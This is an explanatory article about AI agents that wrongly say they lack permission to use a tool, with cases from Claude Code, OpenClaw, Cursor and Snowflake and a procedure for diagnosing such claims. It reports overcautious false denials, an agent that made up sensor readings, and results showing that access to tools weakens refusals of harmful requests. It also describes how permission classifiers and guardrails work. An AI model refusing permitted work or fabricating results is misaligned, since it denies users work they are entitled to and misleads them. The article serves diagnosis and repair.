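# When an AI agent wrongly says it lacks permission to use a tool

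## Tools, permission rules and what the agent is told about them

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. With a booking tool, for example, it can book a meeting room rather than just explain how to book one. The model itself only produces text, so ordinary software called the harness carries out the actions. The harness sends the model its instructions and list of tools, runs the tool calls the model produces, and enforces any permissions the operator has set. Claude Code, a coding assistant built around the Claude models, includes a harness, and many firms write their own to connect a model to their databases or calendars.

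An agent sometimes tells its user that a tool is missing or not permitted when the harness would have run the call. Such a statement is a false denial. The user sees a plausible sentence instead of an error message, and may well give up on the task or look for an administrator. Following a single tool call from start to finish shows how this can happen.

### The tool-call cycle

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, a developer defines a tool by giving it a name, a description of what it does, a schema of the arguments it accepts, and a handler, which is the code that runs when the tool is called. The model receives the name, description and schema as text, which Anthropic bills as input. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude never receives the handler's code, only the schema and the result.

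For example, an assistant in a company's chat program might have a tool named schedule_job, which runs a task at a set time. A user writes, "Send me the sales figures every Monday at eight."

1. The harness sends the model the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tool list and the conversation so far.
2. The model answers. It can write ordinary text, or it can emit a structured request with the name schedule_job and the arguments: what to run, and when.
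3. If the answer contains a tool request, a gate decides whether the call may run. The gate may be a few lines of code in the harness, or a check in an outside service such as a database's access controls.
4. The harness runs the call, or declines to, and adds the result or an error message to the conversation.
5. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers in text alone.

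According to Anthropic, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code runs most tools, so it is also the natural place for a permission check. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's program usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

An agent refuses in words when the model writes text instead of sending a tool request. The cycle then stops without running the permission gate, so nothing has tested what the agent wrote about its permissions.

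### A rule in the prompt and a gate in the harness

Suppose the operator of the scheduling assistant wants only the owner to schedule jobs. The system prompt contains the line "Only the owner may schedule jobs." The gate enforces the same policy by comparing the account behind the session with the owner's account. Now the owner logs in and asks for the Monday sales figures. The harness has a record of who logged in, but the model has no way to tell that this user is the owner. Neither the prompt nor the tool list names the user, and anybody in the company might want those figures.

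The line in the prompt is a permission rule, a general statement of when a tool may be used. Getting from the rule to an answer for this session takes one more fact, and the rule with that fact filled in is the resolved state: "the present user is the owner; scheduling is allowed." The gate works out the resolved state whenever a call arrives. The model has the rule and no way to apply it, so it has to guess, and a rule with an unsettled condition is easy to take for a prohibition. If it answers "Sorry, only the owner can schedule jobs", that is a false denial, delivered to the owner. (The obvious repair is to write the resolved state into the prompt.)

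If a colleague had asked instead, the same sentence would have been correct, even though the model would have had no more information. If the model had then assumed that the colleague was the owner and promised the Monday figures, it would have made the opposite mistake of falsely claiming access. The gate would at least catch that mistake by blocking the call, but it would not catch a false denial.

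Claude Code has the same split between prompt and gate as this made-up assistant. Anthropic says its permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Text in a prompt, or in the CLAUDE.md file where a project keeps its standing instructions, influences what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. Presumably, an administrator who opens a gate but leaves an old prohibition in the prompt also ends up with an agent that has permission to act and instructions not to. A tool's labels can be inaccurate too. A developer can mark a tool as read-only, but Anthropic describes such annotations as "metadata, not enforcement", and the tool can still write to disk if its handler does so.

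The gate may also be a good deal more complicated than any sentence about it. Claude Code's has six steps, which Anthropic lists in order:

- Hooks, which are the operator's own scripts, can reject a call outright.
- Deny rules block matching calls.
- Ask rules send matching calls to a person or to the developer's application for confirmation.
- The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, approves some of what remains.
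- Allow rules approve matching calls.
- A function in the developer's application, the canUseTool callback, decides any call still open.

Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules. A deny rule that covers every command starting with "aws" (the command-line program for Amazon's cloud) therefore also blocks a harmless listing command that a separate allow rule names. An agent that had read only the allow rule would wrongly think it could run that command. The model knows about its permissions only from what the operator chose to write about the permission check and the messages that come back after its calls.

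### Three ways to close a tool

A harness can restrict a tool by removing it from the tool list, by leaving it on the list and blocking calls, or by holding each call until a person approves it. The model has different evidence about whether it can use the tool in each case.

The model gets the least information when a rule removes a tool. In Claude Code, a deny rule that is just a tool name, such as Bash (the tool for shell commands), takes the tool out of Claude's context, so that, as Anthropic says, Claude never sees it. The model can't tell from the tool's absence whether an administrator forbade it, someone misconfigured a server, or nobody ever built it. It can truthfully report that it has no such tool, but if it explains why, it is making the explanation up unless the prompt supplied one.

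An agent can sometimes do a task even without a dedicated tool for it. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic leaves the file-search tools Glob and Grep out of Claude Code's default set, and Claude searches by running the find and grep commands through Bash. Claude would therefore be wrong to decline a search because it has no search tool, even though its tool list doesn't include one.

The model gets no advance notice that a tool is blocked. A narrower deny rule such as Bash(rm *), which covers commands that delete files, leaves Bash on the tool list and stops matching commands only when Claude attempts them, so the list doesn't show which commands are forbidden. Once a call is denied, the denial message is evidence of the block. Anthropic gives the example "Permission to use mcp__workspace__bash has been denied". In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews many actions before they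 run. When it blocks one, Claude also receives a reason, though Anthropic notes that in most sessions the reason is just the name of the matching rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The scheduling tool is blocked in this way for everyone but the owner. It is on the list, but a colleague's call would be denied when attempted.

A tool that requires approval looks like any other until the model calls it. Claude Code then pauses and asks the user to approve the call. If the user chooses Yes, the action runs and Claude gets the result, followed by any comment the user typed. If the user chooses No and adds a comment, Claude receives the comment as the reason for the denial and continues working. In the main conversation, a No without a comment ends Claude's turn. An agent that says such a tool is forbidden isn't strictly making a false denial, since nobody has approved the call yet, but it has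 made a decision that the harness would have left to the user.

A call to the same tool can wait for approval in one run and be denied in another, even though the tool's name and description haven't changed. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code denies every call that would otherwise prompt for approval. Runs started from a script behave similarly by default. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.302 these runs start in the mode that normally asks a person, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule, a hook or a program to grant it. So a command that needs only a keypress to approve in the terminal can fail in a scheduled run.

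### What an allow list means, and who sets the permission mode

The Agent SDK's allowed_tools option approves tools in advance, though its name can be misread as a list of every tool the agent has. A tool left off the list "is still available to Claude", according to Anthropic, and the permission mode determines what happens to any call to it that needs approval. If the list contains only Read and the mode is bypassPermissions, which skips nearly all checks, Claude Code still approves shell commands and file edits. With the same list and the mode set to dontAsk, it refuses any call that would otherwise have prompted someone for approval. The list alone is therefore not enough to tell which other calls will be approved.

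Other settings do determine which tools exist. One is the SDK's `tools` option. Another is the `tools` field for a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for a delegated task. Anthropic says that if the developer fills in this field, the subagent gets only the tools listed there. The rule about allow lists also has an exception. Naming either Glob or Grep in `allowed_tools` at the start of a session restores both search tools on systems where Claude Code normally omits them.

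The opposite option, disallowed_tools, has changed its meaning within the year. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that both options govern approval, "not whether the tool is available to Claude", and that the SDK always denies Bash calls if Bash is listed in disallowed_tools. In the current documentation, a bare entry for a built-in tool hides it from Claude, so going by the two descriptions, a line of configuration that used to leave the tool visible but blocked now removes it from view. Anyone judging whether an agent's claim "I don't have a shell" is true therefore needs to know which version was running.

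Permission modes also cause confusion about who can change them. Typing "you have my permission to do anything" doesn't change the mode, so Claude would be making a false claim of access if it replied that it had switched to full access. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states, "Asking Claude in chat to change the permission mode doesn't work." A later version drops that sentence but still describes a separate control for each interface. In the terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to cycle through the modes or sets one at launch with a flag. In VS Code, the user clicks an indicator. A settings file can set the starting mode for later sessions.

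Auto mode is an exception because its classifier reads the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to push code even where its default rules would allow them. An approval in chat can lift some blocks, but Anthropic requires it to name the specific danger. "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't say which branch Claude may overwrite. An approval that names the branch normally covers only one action. The classifier rereads these statements from the transcript at each check, so they can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. In auto mode, a user's messages can therefore determine whether particular tool calls are allowed, but they can't change the mode.

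### Runs that go ahead without some of their tools

Permissions can also differ between users of the same agent. In Cortex Agents, an agent service from the cloud data company Snowflake, each user acts under a role with its own privileges. Until recently, if the role lacked a privilege on any of the agent's search, data-analysis, MCP (external tool server) or skill tools, the service returned an HTTP error at the first such tool and the user got no answer. Under a change that Snowflake scheduled for September 2, 2026, the agent runs with whichever tools the role can access.

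For each inaccessible tool named in the agent's specification, Snowflake now sends a warning event with the code 399569 and a message that begins TOOL_NOT_ACCESSIBLE. The warning goes to the program that called the agent, with a copy in a trace that administrators can audit. Snowflake's notice doesn't list the model as a recipient. If the model doesn't receive the warning, the calling program is told exactly which grant is missing, but the agent, when asked about the tool, can at best say that it doesn't have it. Operators can instead set the agent to reject the run with one error that lists every inaccessible tool it checked, or to keep the old behaviour.

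Snowflake doesn't check privileges at the start for custom functions and stored procedures (code that customers write and keep in the database). If the agent calls one without the right privilege, the call fails when it runs, and the agent continues with the error in its context. A missing grant can therefore leave the agent either without the tool or with an explicit error, depending only on the kind of tool.

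Snowflake made the change partly so that a single agent can serve people with different privileges. But a line in that agent's instructions such as "you can search the contract archive" will then be true for some callers and false for others.

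## Checking whether a denial is false

An investigator can't tell from a refusal's wording whether it is true. The scheduling assistant's reply was false for the owner, but the same reply would have been true for a colleague. The investigator has to find out what the harness would have done for that user, in that session, at that moment, by checking together the tool list sent with the request, the gate's decision, and the log of calls the model attempted.

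### The three records

The tool list must be the one the harness sent with the refused request. A configuration file only shows what the operator intended, which can differ from what the harness sent. In OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects agents to chat programs such as Telegram, each session stores its own tool list. According to Codi-E Blog's *Debugging an Owner-Only Tool Policy in OpenClaw*, a session that began before a configuration change keeps using the old list, even after a restart.

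The gate's decision has to be for the same user and the same kind of session as the denial. OSV's security advisory *GHSA 39mp 545q w789* explains that OpenClaw checks whether a sender is the owner separately from whether the sender may give commands, so someone can be allowed to give commands without being treated as the owner. How a session starts can matter as much as who is using it. Until OpenClaw merged *fix(cron): restore owner-only tools for isolated runs*, its scheduled runs lacked the owner-only tools that local runs had.

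If the model never attempted a call, there is no permission decision to check yet, so the investigator has to make the call through the harness, as the same user, in a session started the same way. A harmless call is sensible, such as listing the scheduled jobs instead of creating one. But some gates, including Claude Code's, also check the arguments, so a successful listing doesn't prove that the agent was allowed to create a job.

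The log of attempted calls shows whether the agent tried the tool and was denied, in which case it is reporting what happened. An agent that never made the call inferred its answer from the prompt and the tool list, but it may still be right, because the tool may be missing. Claude Code's auto mode now shows the classifier's reason for each denial in the transcript and under recent denials in the `/permissions` menu.

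### Why asking the agent is weak evidence

Logs are a more reliable check than asking the agent which tools it has. The model answers from the same prompt and tool list that led to the refusal, so a line that misled it can easily mislead it again. It also can't see the gate.

Even an accurate answer can describe a different session from the one where the tool is missing. In the Codi-E Blog post, the developer was trying to get OpenClaw's scheduling tool to work and sent the agent "List all your tools" from the command line. The agent listed 23, including the scheduling tool, but the tool was still missing on Telegram, where the developer wanted to use it.

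In *Foundry Agent Refusing to Use Tools*, Abanes (2026), a user of Microsoft's Foundry platform, describes an agent that stopped using its three connected data sources and made up readings instead. When Abanes pointed this out, the agent apologised and said it would use the tool next time. But the trace Abanes posted for one of the connections contained an empty tool list, with the status "OK". If the lists for the other two were also empty, the agent had promised to use tools it didn't have.

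### The four outcomes

With the records in hand, the agent's statement falls into one of four cells.

| | Agent says it can use the tool | Agent says it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool present and gate open** | True claim of access | False denial |
| **Tool absent or gate closed** | False claim of access | True denial |

A call waiting for a person's approval belongs in neither row until that person answers. Until then, the accurate statement is "this needs your approval". If nobody is there to approve the call and the harness automatically denies it, the gate is closed.

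"True denial" means only that the agent described its access correctly. The agent's permissions may still be wrong and need fixing. The agent may also have been right by luck, as the scheduling assistant would be with a colleague.

### Refusals that are not about access

An agent may decline because it judges a request harmful. The table has no cell for that, since the objection can be right even when the gate is open. Refusals over harm and claims to lack permission also respond to different things, and a careless test can confuse them. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs such requests with tools that could carry them out. They kept each request the same and varied the instructions and available tools. Encouraging tool use in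 the system prompt without offering any tools made little consistent difference. Adding the relevant tools lowered the refusal rate in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for a conversational reply. Also instructing the models to carry out the request lowered refusals further. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% in plain conversation to 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B's fell from 93.5% to 78.0%.

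If a refusal disappears once someone adds a tool to the list, missing access may not have been the cause. The tool's presence may have weakened an objection to harm. Someone has to read the reply to tell these causes apart, because call logs show no call to the target function in either case. Rodríguez and colleagues scored compliance in the conditions with tools by looking for those calls, so their measure doesn't distinguish a model that objects to the harm from one that says it has no access.

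An agent may give both reasons in one reply, such as "I don't have access to the customer database, and deleting these records could break the law." The investigator should check the claim about access against the record of the agent's tools and permissions, and judge the legal concern separately. If the agent had the database tool and permission to use it, the reply contains a false denial, even if the legal concern is sound. The agent may still refuse to delete the customer records after the access claim is corrected, perhaps rightly.

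A tool can also fail after the gate lets a call through. If a database times out, "I couldn't get the figures because the database didn't respond" is a true report, while "I'm not allowed to read the database" is a false denial. Some services enforce permissions inside the tool, so the error text is worth reading before deciding whether a denial is false. A failed call to one of Snowflake's custom functions, for instance, can itself be a permission denial.

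Sometimes a model neither calls the tool nor says anything about access. It explains how to schedule a job instead of scheduling it, or it invents a reading, as Abanes's agent did. The reply to Abanes on Microsoft's forum, which Microsoft labels as AI-generated, suggests a reasonable way to look for the cause. If the tool list in the trace is empty, the problem is in the connection or the tool configuration, and rewriting the instructions won't help. If the list contains tools but the model doesn't call any, the developer can set `tool_choice` to "required", which forces the model to call one. The log will then contain a gate decision.

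### A scheduling tool that the harness had removed

The Codi-E developer's OpenClaw agent could read files, run shell commands and search the web, but every attempt to use the cron scheduling tool returned "Tool cron not found." In OpenClaw, this tool lets the agent create and manage scheduled jobs, and a separate scheduler runs them. The error looked like a false denial because the logs recorded the scheduler starting normally and a daily report was going out on time, but this evidence showed only that the scheduler worked.

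The developer changed the configuration five times with no effect. One change removed cron's group from the deny list, and another switched to a profile that enables every group of tools. The developer then searched the harness's code and found a function that runs after all of those settings are applied. It removes cron and two other tools from the agent's tool list unless the sender is the owner, and it logs no warning. The configuration was missing `commands.ownerAllowFrom`, the setting that names the owner. OpenClaw therefore treated nobody as the owner and hid the tools from everyone, so the agent really didn't have cron.

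In an earlier version, OpenClaw's gateway tool, which is also reserved for the owner, gave a better clue by answering other people's calls with "Tool restricted to owner senders." OpenClaw's *fix(security): centralize owner-only tool gating and scope maps* removed that check from the tool itself. A second advisory, OSV's *GHSA 2hm8 rqrm xfjq* (2026), describes the same change as part of a security fix in version 2026.2.19. Central enforcement is easier to keep consistent, but an agent can't tell its user about an owner rule when the tool is missing from its list.

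Filling in the owner setting and clearing the stored sessions got the tool working from the command line, where OpenClaw always treats the user as the owner. Telegram needed a further fix because the harness correctly identified the developer as the owner but lost that value before it reached the function that filters the tools. The developer patched the function to treat every sender as the owner, and relied on a separate list of permitted Telegram users to keep strangers out.

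That patch would be a bad idea for an agent that several people share. OpenClaw once had the opposite fault, according to Mondoo's *GHSA wpg9 4g4v f9rc*. In version 2026.3.1, the code for Discord voice chat didn't pass on whether the speaker was the owner, and the harness treated the missing value as yes. Another person in the voice channel could have reached the scheduling tool.

OpenClaw has since merged *fix(auth): treat unconfigured-owner sessions as owner for ownerOnly tools* (pull request 26331), by widingmarcus-cyber and jalehman. If the operator hasn't named an owner, OpenClaw now treats an identified sender in a direct chat as one, but not a sender in a group chat. If the operator has named owners, OpenClaw still uses that list. This change would have prevented the first half of the developer's problem. It probably wouldn't have fixed the Telegram half, because it changes the step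 that identifies the owner, and that step was already working correctly on the developer's machine.

### A search tool that no allow list permitted

*My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes a two-week trial in September that was meant to compare a new search tool with an old one. Adrian Saxton runs a group of agents at home. Every agent's file named the new tool, and the routing notes told the agents to prefer it and fall back on the old one if necessary. Saxton also called the search service directly and got a correct answer. The agents still couldn't use the new tool because the OpenClaw tool was missing from the list of tools they were allowed to use.

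On the first day, Saxton ran one job as a scheduled run, with only the permissions such a run has. The agent called the new search tool, and the harness returned a message that permission hadn't been granted, because Saxton had never added the tool to any allow list. If the agent had told him it wasn't allowed to use the tool, it would have been right, and its instructions would have been misleading. Adding one line to the permissions fixed the fault, and the same job then returned results from the tool.

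Without that run, Saxton might not have heard of any denial. His agents would have tried the new tool, been refused and switched to the old one as instructed, leaving a single line about it in each transcript. After two weeks, his comparison of the two tools would have contained only results from the old one. His direct call had missed the problem because it didn't pass through the permission layer. He now tests a tool from inside an agent started the way it normally starts, and he treats an interactive session, a subagent and a scheduled job as separate cases.

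### A classifier that may have misread a summary

In the third case, the gate itself may have been wrong. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to decide whether to allow an agent's tool calls, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In *`Permission for this action was denied by the Claude Code aut` と出るときに見分けたいこと*, the troubleshooting writer claudehowto (2026) summarises a user's report about the classifier, filed as issue 77158 in Claude Code's public repository. The user says that when Claude Code condensed a long conversation, the classifier mistook text inserted at that point for a lasting instruction and denied the next legitimate tool call. The user reports the same result with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

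The design of auto mode makes this believable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. If the inserted text reached the classifier as a user message, the classifier could have mistaken it for an order from the user. This mechanism is a guess, though, and the only evidence for the fault is one user's account, reported secondhand. Claudehowto didn't reproduce the fault, and described the issue as unresolved in August.

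The same note covers a second report, issue 82170, in which one agent had to countersign another's work. The database already required the two agents to be different. According to the report, the classifier blocked the countersignature, misclassifying it as an agent approving its own work.

Anthropic found that the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. If an agent reports such a block, its denial is true, and rewriting its system prompt to say "you have permission" would not change the classifier's decision.

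Claude Code can deny a call that nothing has judged dangerous. With the `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting, which Anthropic added in its November 6 release, the harness denies any call that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. Since that release, auto mode with telemetry off also asks about or denies some calls only because Anthropic's server can't check them.

### From the outcome to the repair

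The checks below run in the order that rules out the most with the least work.

1. Separate any objection to harm from the claim about access. Take the objection up with the model, or with the operator's instructions on what the agent should refuse, and carry on with the claim about access.
2. Look for the tool on the list that the harness sent. If it isn't there, the denial is true. If the operator meant the agent to have it, check the configuration first: the connection, the deny rules, any owner setting. If those are right and the tool still doesn't arrive, the fault is in the harness's own gate code, as it was on Telegram.
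3. If the tool is on the list, look for an attempted call. When the gate denied it, read the reason. A permission that nobody granted needs a change to the configuration, and a rule or classifier that misjudged the call needs a repair to the gate. A correct block needs neither. If the call got past the gate and then failed for some other reason, repair the tool.
4. If there was no call, make one as the same user, in a session started the same way. If the gate refuses, go back to the repairs in step 3. If the call runs, the agent made a false denial. Search the prompt for a permission rule whose condition it leaves open, or for a prohibition that no longer applies, and rewrite it.
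5. If the prompt contains nothing of that sort, or the false denial survives the rewrite, suspect the model. Requiring a tool call or trying another model will show whether the behaviour changes.
6. If the agent claimed access that it didn't have, decide first whether the user should have it. If so, change the configuration or the gate. If not, take the promise out of the prompt.

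## How permission wording makes an open gate look closed

The scheduling assistant refused its owner because its prompt contained a rule but didn't say who had logged in. An unstated condition like this is one of four prompt faults that can cause a false denial. The others are a reminder left over from an earlier mode, a ban separated from its exception, and a list of approved tools that looks like a list of every tool. In each sample below, the harness would run the call or ask the user to approve it.

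### A condition that the prompt never settles

> Only the owner may schedule jobs. Before scheduling anything, check that the user is authorized.

The second sentence makes the agent more likely to wrongly refuse the owner. It reads like a check that must succeed before the agent may call the tool, but the agent has no way to perform it. The agent can then easily go from "I can't confirm that you are authorized" to "you aren't authorized".

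Researchers write prompts like this too. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tests whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse them in tool calls. One of its system prompts includes the instruction "Before calling any tool, verify that the requested action is authorized". The agent has to work out what is authorized from its role, such as assistant on a drug trial. That suits a study of caution, but an agent given the same instruction in a working product may have no way to check.

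A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem, because the missing fact isn't in the text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) proves this for guardrails, which are programs that screen what an agent is about to send. Two sessions can look identical to a guardrail even though the action is authorized in only one of them. If the guardrail answers "authorized" with probability q, it is right with probability q in the authorized session and 1 − q in the other, which averages to one half for any q. On 64 such pairs, always giving the same answer got 64 of 128 decisions right, and consulting the policy got all 128. Those scores follow from how the researchers built the pairs, so they illustrate the proof and don't measure any real guardrail. An agent that has the owner rule but doesn't know who is logged in has the same problem.

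### A reminder that outlives its mode

> Plan mode is active. Do not edit files or run commands that change anything.

The user finishes planning, switches to normal mode and asks for the edit. If the harness keeps sending the reminder, or leaves the old one in the conversation with nothing to cancel it, the agent will probably conclude that editing is still forbidden.

This seems to have happened in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent has separate modes for changing code (Agent), answering questions (Ask) and planning (Plan). In the forum report *Mode dropdown shows Agent but assistant is stuck in Plan/Ask mode*, a user selected Agent, but the agent repeated plan-mode reminders and offered only plans and explanations. Cursor's staff said that the interface can show Agent while the model receives the instructions for Plan or Ask. They gave the same explanation for the command-line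 version in *Cursor CLI Agent mode appears enabled, but assistant remains stuck in Ask/read-only*. They advised users to start a new chat in Agent mode, or to tell the agent that it is in Agent mode and should edit the files directly.

Nobody in the first thread tested whether an edit would have run. The dropdown alone might have been wrong, with the rest of Cursor still in Plan mode and the gate closed. Another thread, *GPT-5.4 thinks its in ask mode even in agent mode*, has evidence both ways. The first user says the agent starts coding once told that it is in Agent mode. Telling it this presumably didn't change the gate, so edits would probably have run all along, and the earlier refusals were false denials. Another user argued with the agent for about four messages without success and had to switch to Ask mode and back, which could have reset the gate as well as the prompt. Cursor later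 announced in the thread that an update had fixed the mismatch.

According to *Cursor IDE Agent chat mode enforcement*, a user reported in July 2026 that Cursor was blocking an agent from writing files. The user had approved a plan and believed the chat was in Agent mode, but Cursor rejected the agent's attempts with a message beginning "You are in ask mode". If the agent had then said that it couldn't edit, it would have been right. Cursor's staff couldn't reproduce the problem. When they asked for a screenshot, the user instead posted an error about a safety script that had failed to start, which looks like a separate fault.

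Cursor's agents have also made the opposite mistake. In *Agent doesn't realize what mode it's on* and *Agent doesn't know it lacks Edit access*, users describe them trying to change code in Ask or Plan mode. In the second, from a July 2025 version, the user says Ask mode withholds edit access from the model. If so, Ask mode had a real gate then, and an investigator can't assume that edits would have run just because the dropdown showed Agent.

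These threads can't show how much damage a wrong notice does. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured this in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, though for steps in a project rather than for permissions. Their agent worked through a purchasing plan while a scripted user asked for steps out of order. At each request, a separate model call identified the step the user meant, and the harness added a notice telling the agent whether that step was ready, blocked, cancelled or already done. With the standard phrasing of requests, the call always identified the right step, and Qwen3-235B completed 92% of 64 projects without an error. When another model reworded the requests, the call still identified the right step 97.7% of the time, but only 58% of projects succeeded. In 12 of the 27 failed projects, the agent left a requested step undone. In 11 of those 12, the harness had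 identified the wrong step, so the agent followed a notice that wrongly marked unfinished work as done or blocked. Agents that got no notices did no worse with the reworded requests than with the standard ones.

Correcting the reminder may not fully solve the problem, because models sometimes keep obeying a requirement after the user withdraws it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) calls this revocation inertia. In a small stress test, models returned to withdrawn requirements at rates of 0.10 to 0.65, but almost never broke requirements still in force. In *StateWise* (2026), an untrained baseline returned to withdrawn requirements at a rate of 0.09 to 0.13 on every turn after the change. Extra training removed most of these relapses without making the model any better at recording which rules were current, so the baseline had apparently registered the withdrawal and followed the old rule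 anyway. The requirements in that study included bans on commas and digits, and models might respond differently to a withdrawn ban on editing files.

### A ban whose exception is somewhere else

> You are in read-only mode. Do not modify any files.

Suppose the prompt bans file edits in this mode, but the operator lets the agent edit one file, the plan it is drafting. The prompt may mention this exception forty lines after the ban, or the exception may exist only in the gate's configuration. When the user asks for a change to the plan, the agent applies the ban and says it can't edit files.

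Cursor users reported this behaviour in March 2026, in *Plan mode cannot edit plan files (.plan.md) even though it's supposed to*. In Plan mode, the agent created a plan file, then refused to update it and explained how the user could make the changes by hand. The same edit went through when the first user switched to Agent mode, but that doesn't show whether Plan mode would have allowed it. A second user got the agent to update the file in Plan mode by arguing with it for two or three messages, so in that session the gate seems to have been open and the refusals false. This user had also seen the agent refer, in its displayed reasoning, to being read-only because of Plan mode.

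Cursor's staff called it a known issue and suggested explicitly asking the model to edit the plan file directly, which they said "sometimes helps the model get past the limitation". Nobody posted the system prompt, so it's unclear from the thread whether the exception was missing from the prompt, badly placed, or clearly stated but ignored by the model.

The programmer Armin Ronacher examined the implementation of Claude Code's equivalent mode for *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (December 2025). He found that the harness repeatedly reminds the agent that it is in read-only mode, while the tools for writing files stay available. The agent appears to use the ordinary edit tool on its own plan file. Ronacher found no enforcement beyond the prompt, though he had expected the tools themselves to become read-only.

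The reminder he quotes forbids edits "with the exception of the plan file mentioned below". The exception is hard to miss because it is in the same sentence as the ban. But the reminder also says it overrides any other instructions the agent has received. If a harness kept sending it after the user had left plan mode, those instructions would include the user's own correction.

In a harness built as Ronacher describes, an agent in plan mode that says "I can't edit files" is wrong, because the restriction is an instruction that nothing enforces, and the edit would run. The agent could accurately say, "You've asked me to plan before making changes." It should still leave the code alone, since the user chose the mode and hasn't approved the plan yet.

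### Approved tools mistaken for all the tools

> Approved tools: read_calendar, search_contacts.

The operator means that these two tools run without confirmation. The tool list also includes schedule_job, which runs once the user approves the call. When asked to schedule the Monday figures, the agent replies that it has no scheduling tool. This is false whether or not the user would have approved the call. A developer can misread Anthropic's `allowed_tools` option in much the same way.

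*OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user asked, includes prompts with both kinds of list, which can look similar. The baseline prompt describes what exists by telling the agent that it has "access to the following tools". Another prompt introduces its list with "You may ONLY use the following tools for this request" and then tells the agent not to call any others, so an agent that declined to use anything else would be following the prompt correctly. A bare heading such as "Approved tools" could mean that these tools exist, that the agent may use only these tools, or that these tools skip a confirmation.

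No published case seems to trace a false denial to this misreading. It is reasonable to check a prompt for wording that could cause it, but nobody has shown how often agents make the mistake.

### A simple model of the decision

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why declining can look sensible when a prompt leaves permission unclear. It doesn't describe what happens inside a language model.

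Say that a permitted call is worth b, a forbidden call costs c, and declining is worth nothing either way. If the gate is open with probability p, a call has an expected value of

pb − (1 − p)c.

This is positive only when p is greater than c/(b + c). If a forbidden call does four times as much harm as a permitted one does good (b = 1 and c = 4), the threshold is 0.8.

Now suppose that the prompt allows scheduling only by the owner, only from a company laptop and only outside the month-end freeze. The harness has data showing that all three conditions hold, but the prompt doesn't include it. The agent assigns each condition a 90% probability, which would justify the call if there were only one condition. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That is below the threshold, and the expected value of calling is about −0.36, so the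 agent declines.

Telling the agent that one condition holds raises p to 0.81, which only just justifies the call. Stating the result, "scheduling is allowed in this session", settles all three conditions at once. Even if the agent allows a 2% chance that the statement is out of date, p is 0.98 and the call is clearly worth making. (Real conditions often go together. If the owner nearly always works from a company laptop, the combined probability is higher than 0.73, though it can't exceed 0.9.)

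The harm c from attempting a forbidden call depends heavily on whether there is a gate. If the harness will block the call, the attempt may cause little more than a short delay and an error message. With c = 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and an agent at 0.73 should try the call. But an agent often can't tell from the prompt whether anything will stop a forbidden call, and in some harnesses nothing will.

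The agent can also ask. If a question carries a penalty of 0.2 for the user's time and annoyance and gets a correct answer, asking is worth 0.73 − 0.2, or 0.53, which is more than either declining or calling at c = 4. So under this model, an uncertain agent has a reason not to make the call, but not a reason to tell the user flatly that the call is forbidden when it estimates that the call is probably allowed.

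### When caution is correct

Not every refusal that follows an unclear rule is a fault in the agent. If a colleague asks the scheduling assistant to schedule a job and the harness has no gate, an agent that assumes the request is allowed will break the owner's rule. An operator who writes "only the owner" presumably wants the agent to hold back when it doesn't know who is asking.

One of the Cursor refusals can be defended on similar grounds. According to *GPT-5.4 thinks its in ask mode even in agent mode*, a user told the agent that it was in Agent mode, and it replied that "the current system state is Ask mode, which I'm required to obey". This frustrated the user, who had in fact selected Agent. But if users could override the operator's restrictions just by typing a sentence, the restrictions would offer little protection. The agent seems to have been sensible to trust the system state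 over the user, but the system state it received was wrong. If so, the harness needs fixing, and training the agent to give way when users argue could make it less safe.

If an agent stopped refusing once it was told the missing fact, that wouldn't show whether it had been at fault, because a cautious agent and one that had misread the rule as a prohibition would both then make the call. The wording of the refusal is a better indication. "I can't tell from here whether you're the owner" is true and leaves the user something to do. An agent that says "You don't have permission to schedule jobs" is making a claim about the gate that it has no grounds for. The agent may also have refused for a reason unrelated to how the permission rule was worded, such as its tool list or its training.

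### What experiments show about rules and resolved states

No published experiment seems to have given an agent a working tool and an open gate, then varied only whether the prompt stated the permission rule or its result. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, comes closest. It runs each case with the policy in ordinary language, with that policy as a structured Boolean rule, and with the ordinary-language policy plus the correct authorization decision. But its tools record unauthorized calls without blocking them, so there is no gate for the agent to describe wrongly.

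The closest measurements come from *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on synthetic office tasks such as publishing a report. A ledger recorded which actions really needed approval. The original system prompt contained the sentence "Some actions need approval," which left the agent to guess which ones. Chu replaced it with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it." On 60 task templates kept back for testing, this cut the number of runs with a needless request for permission from 485 to 178 out of 3,840. Requests for necessary approvals hardly changed, going from 2,205 to 2,199. In an earlier round on 24 other templates, the same change cut runs with needless requests from 278 to 112 out of 1,920.

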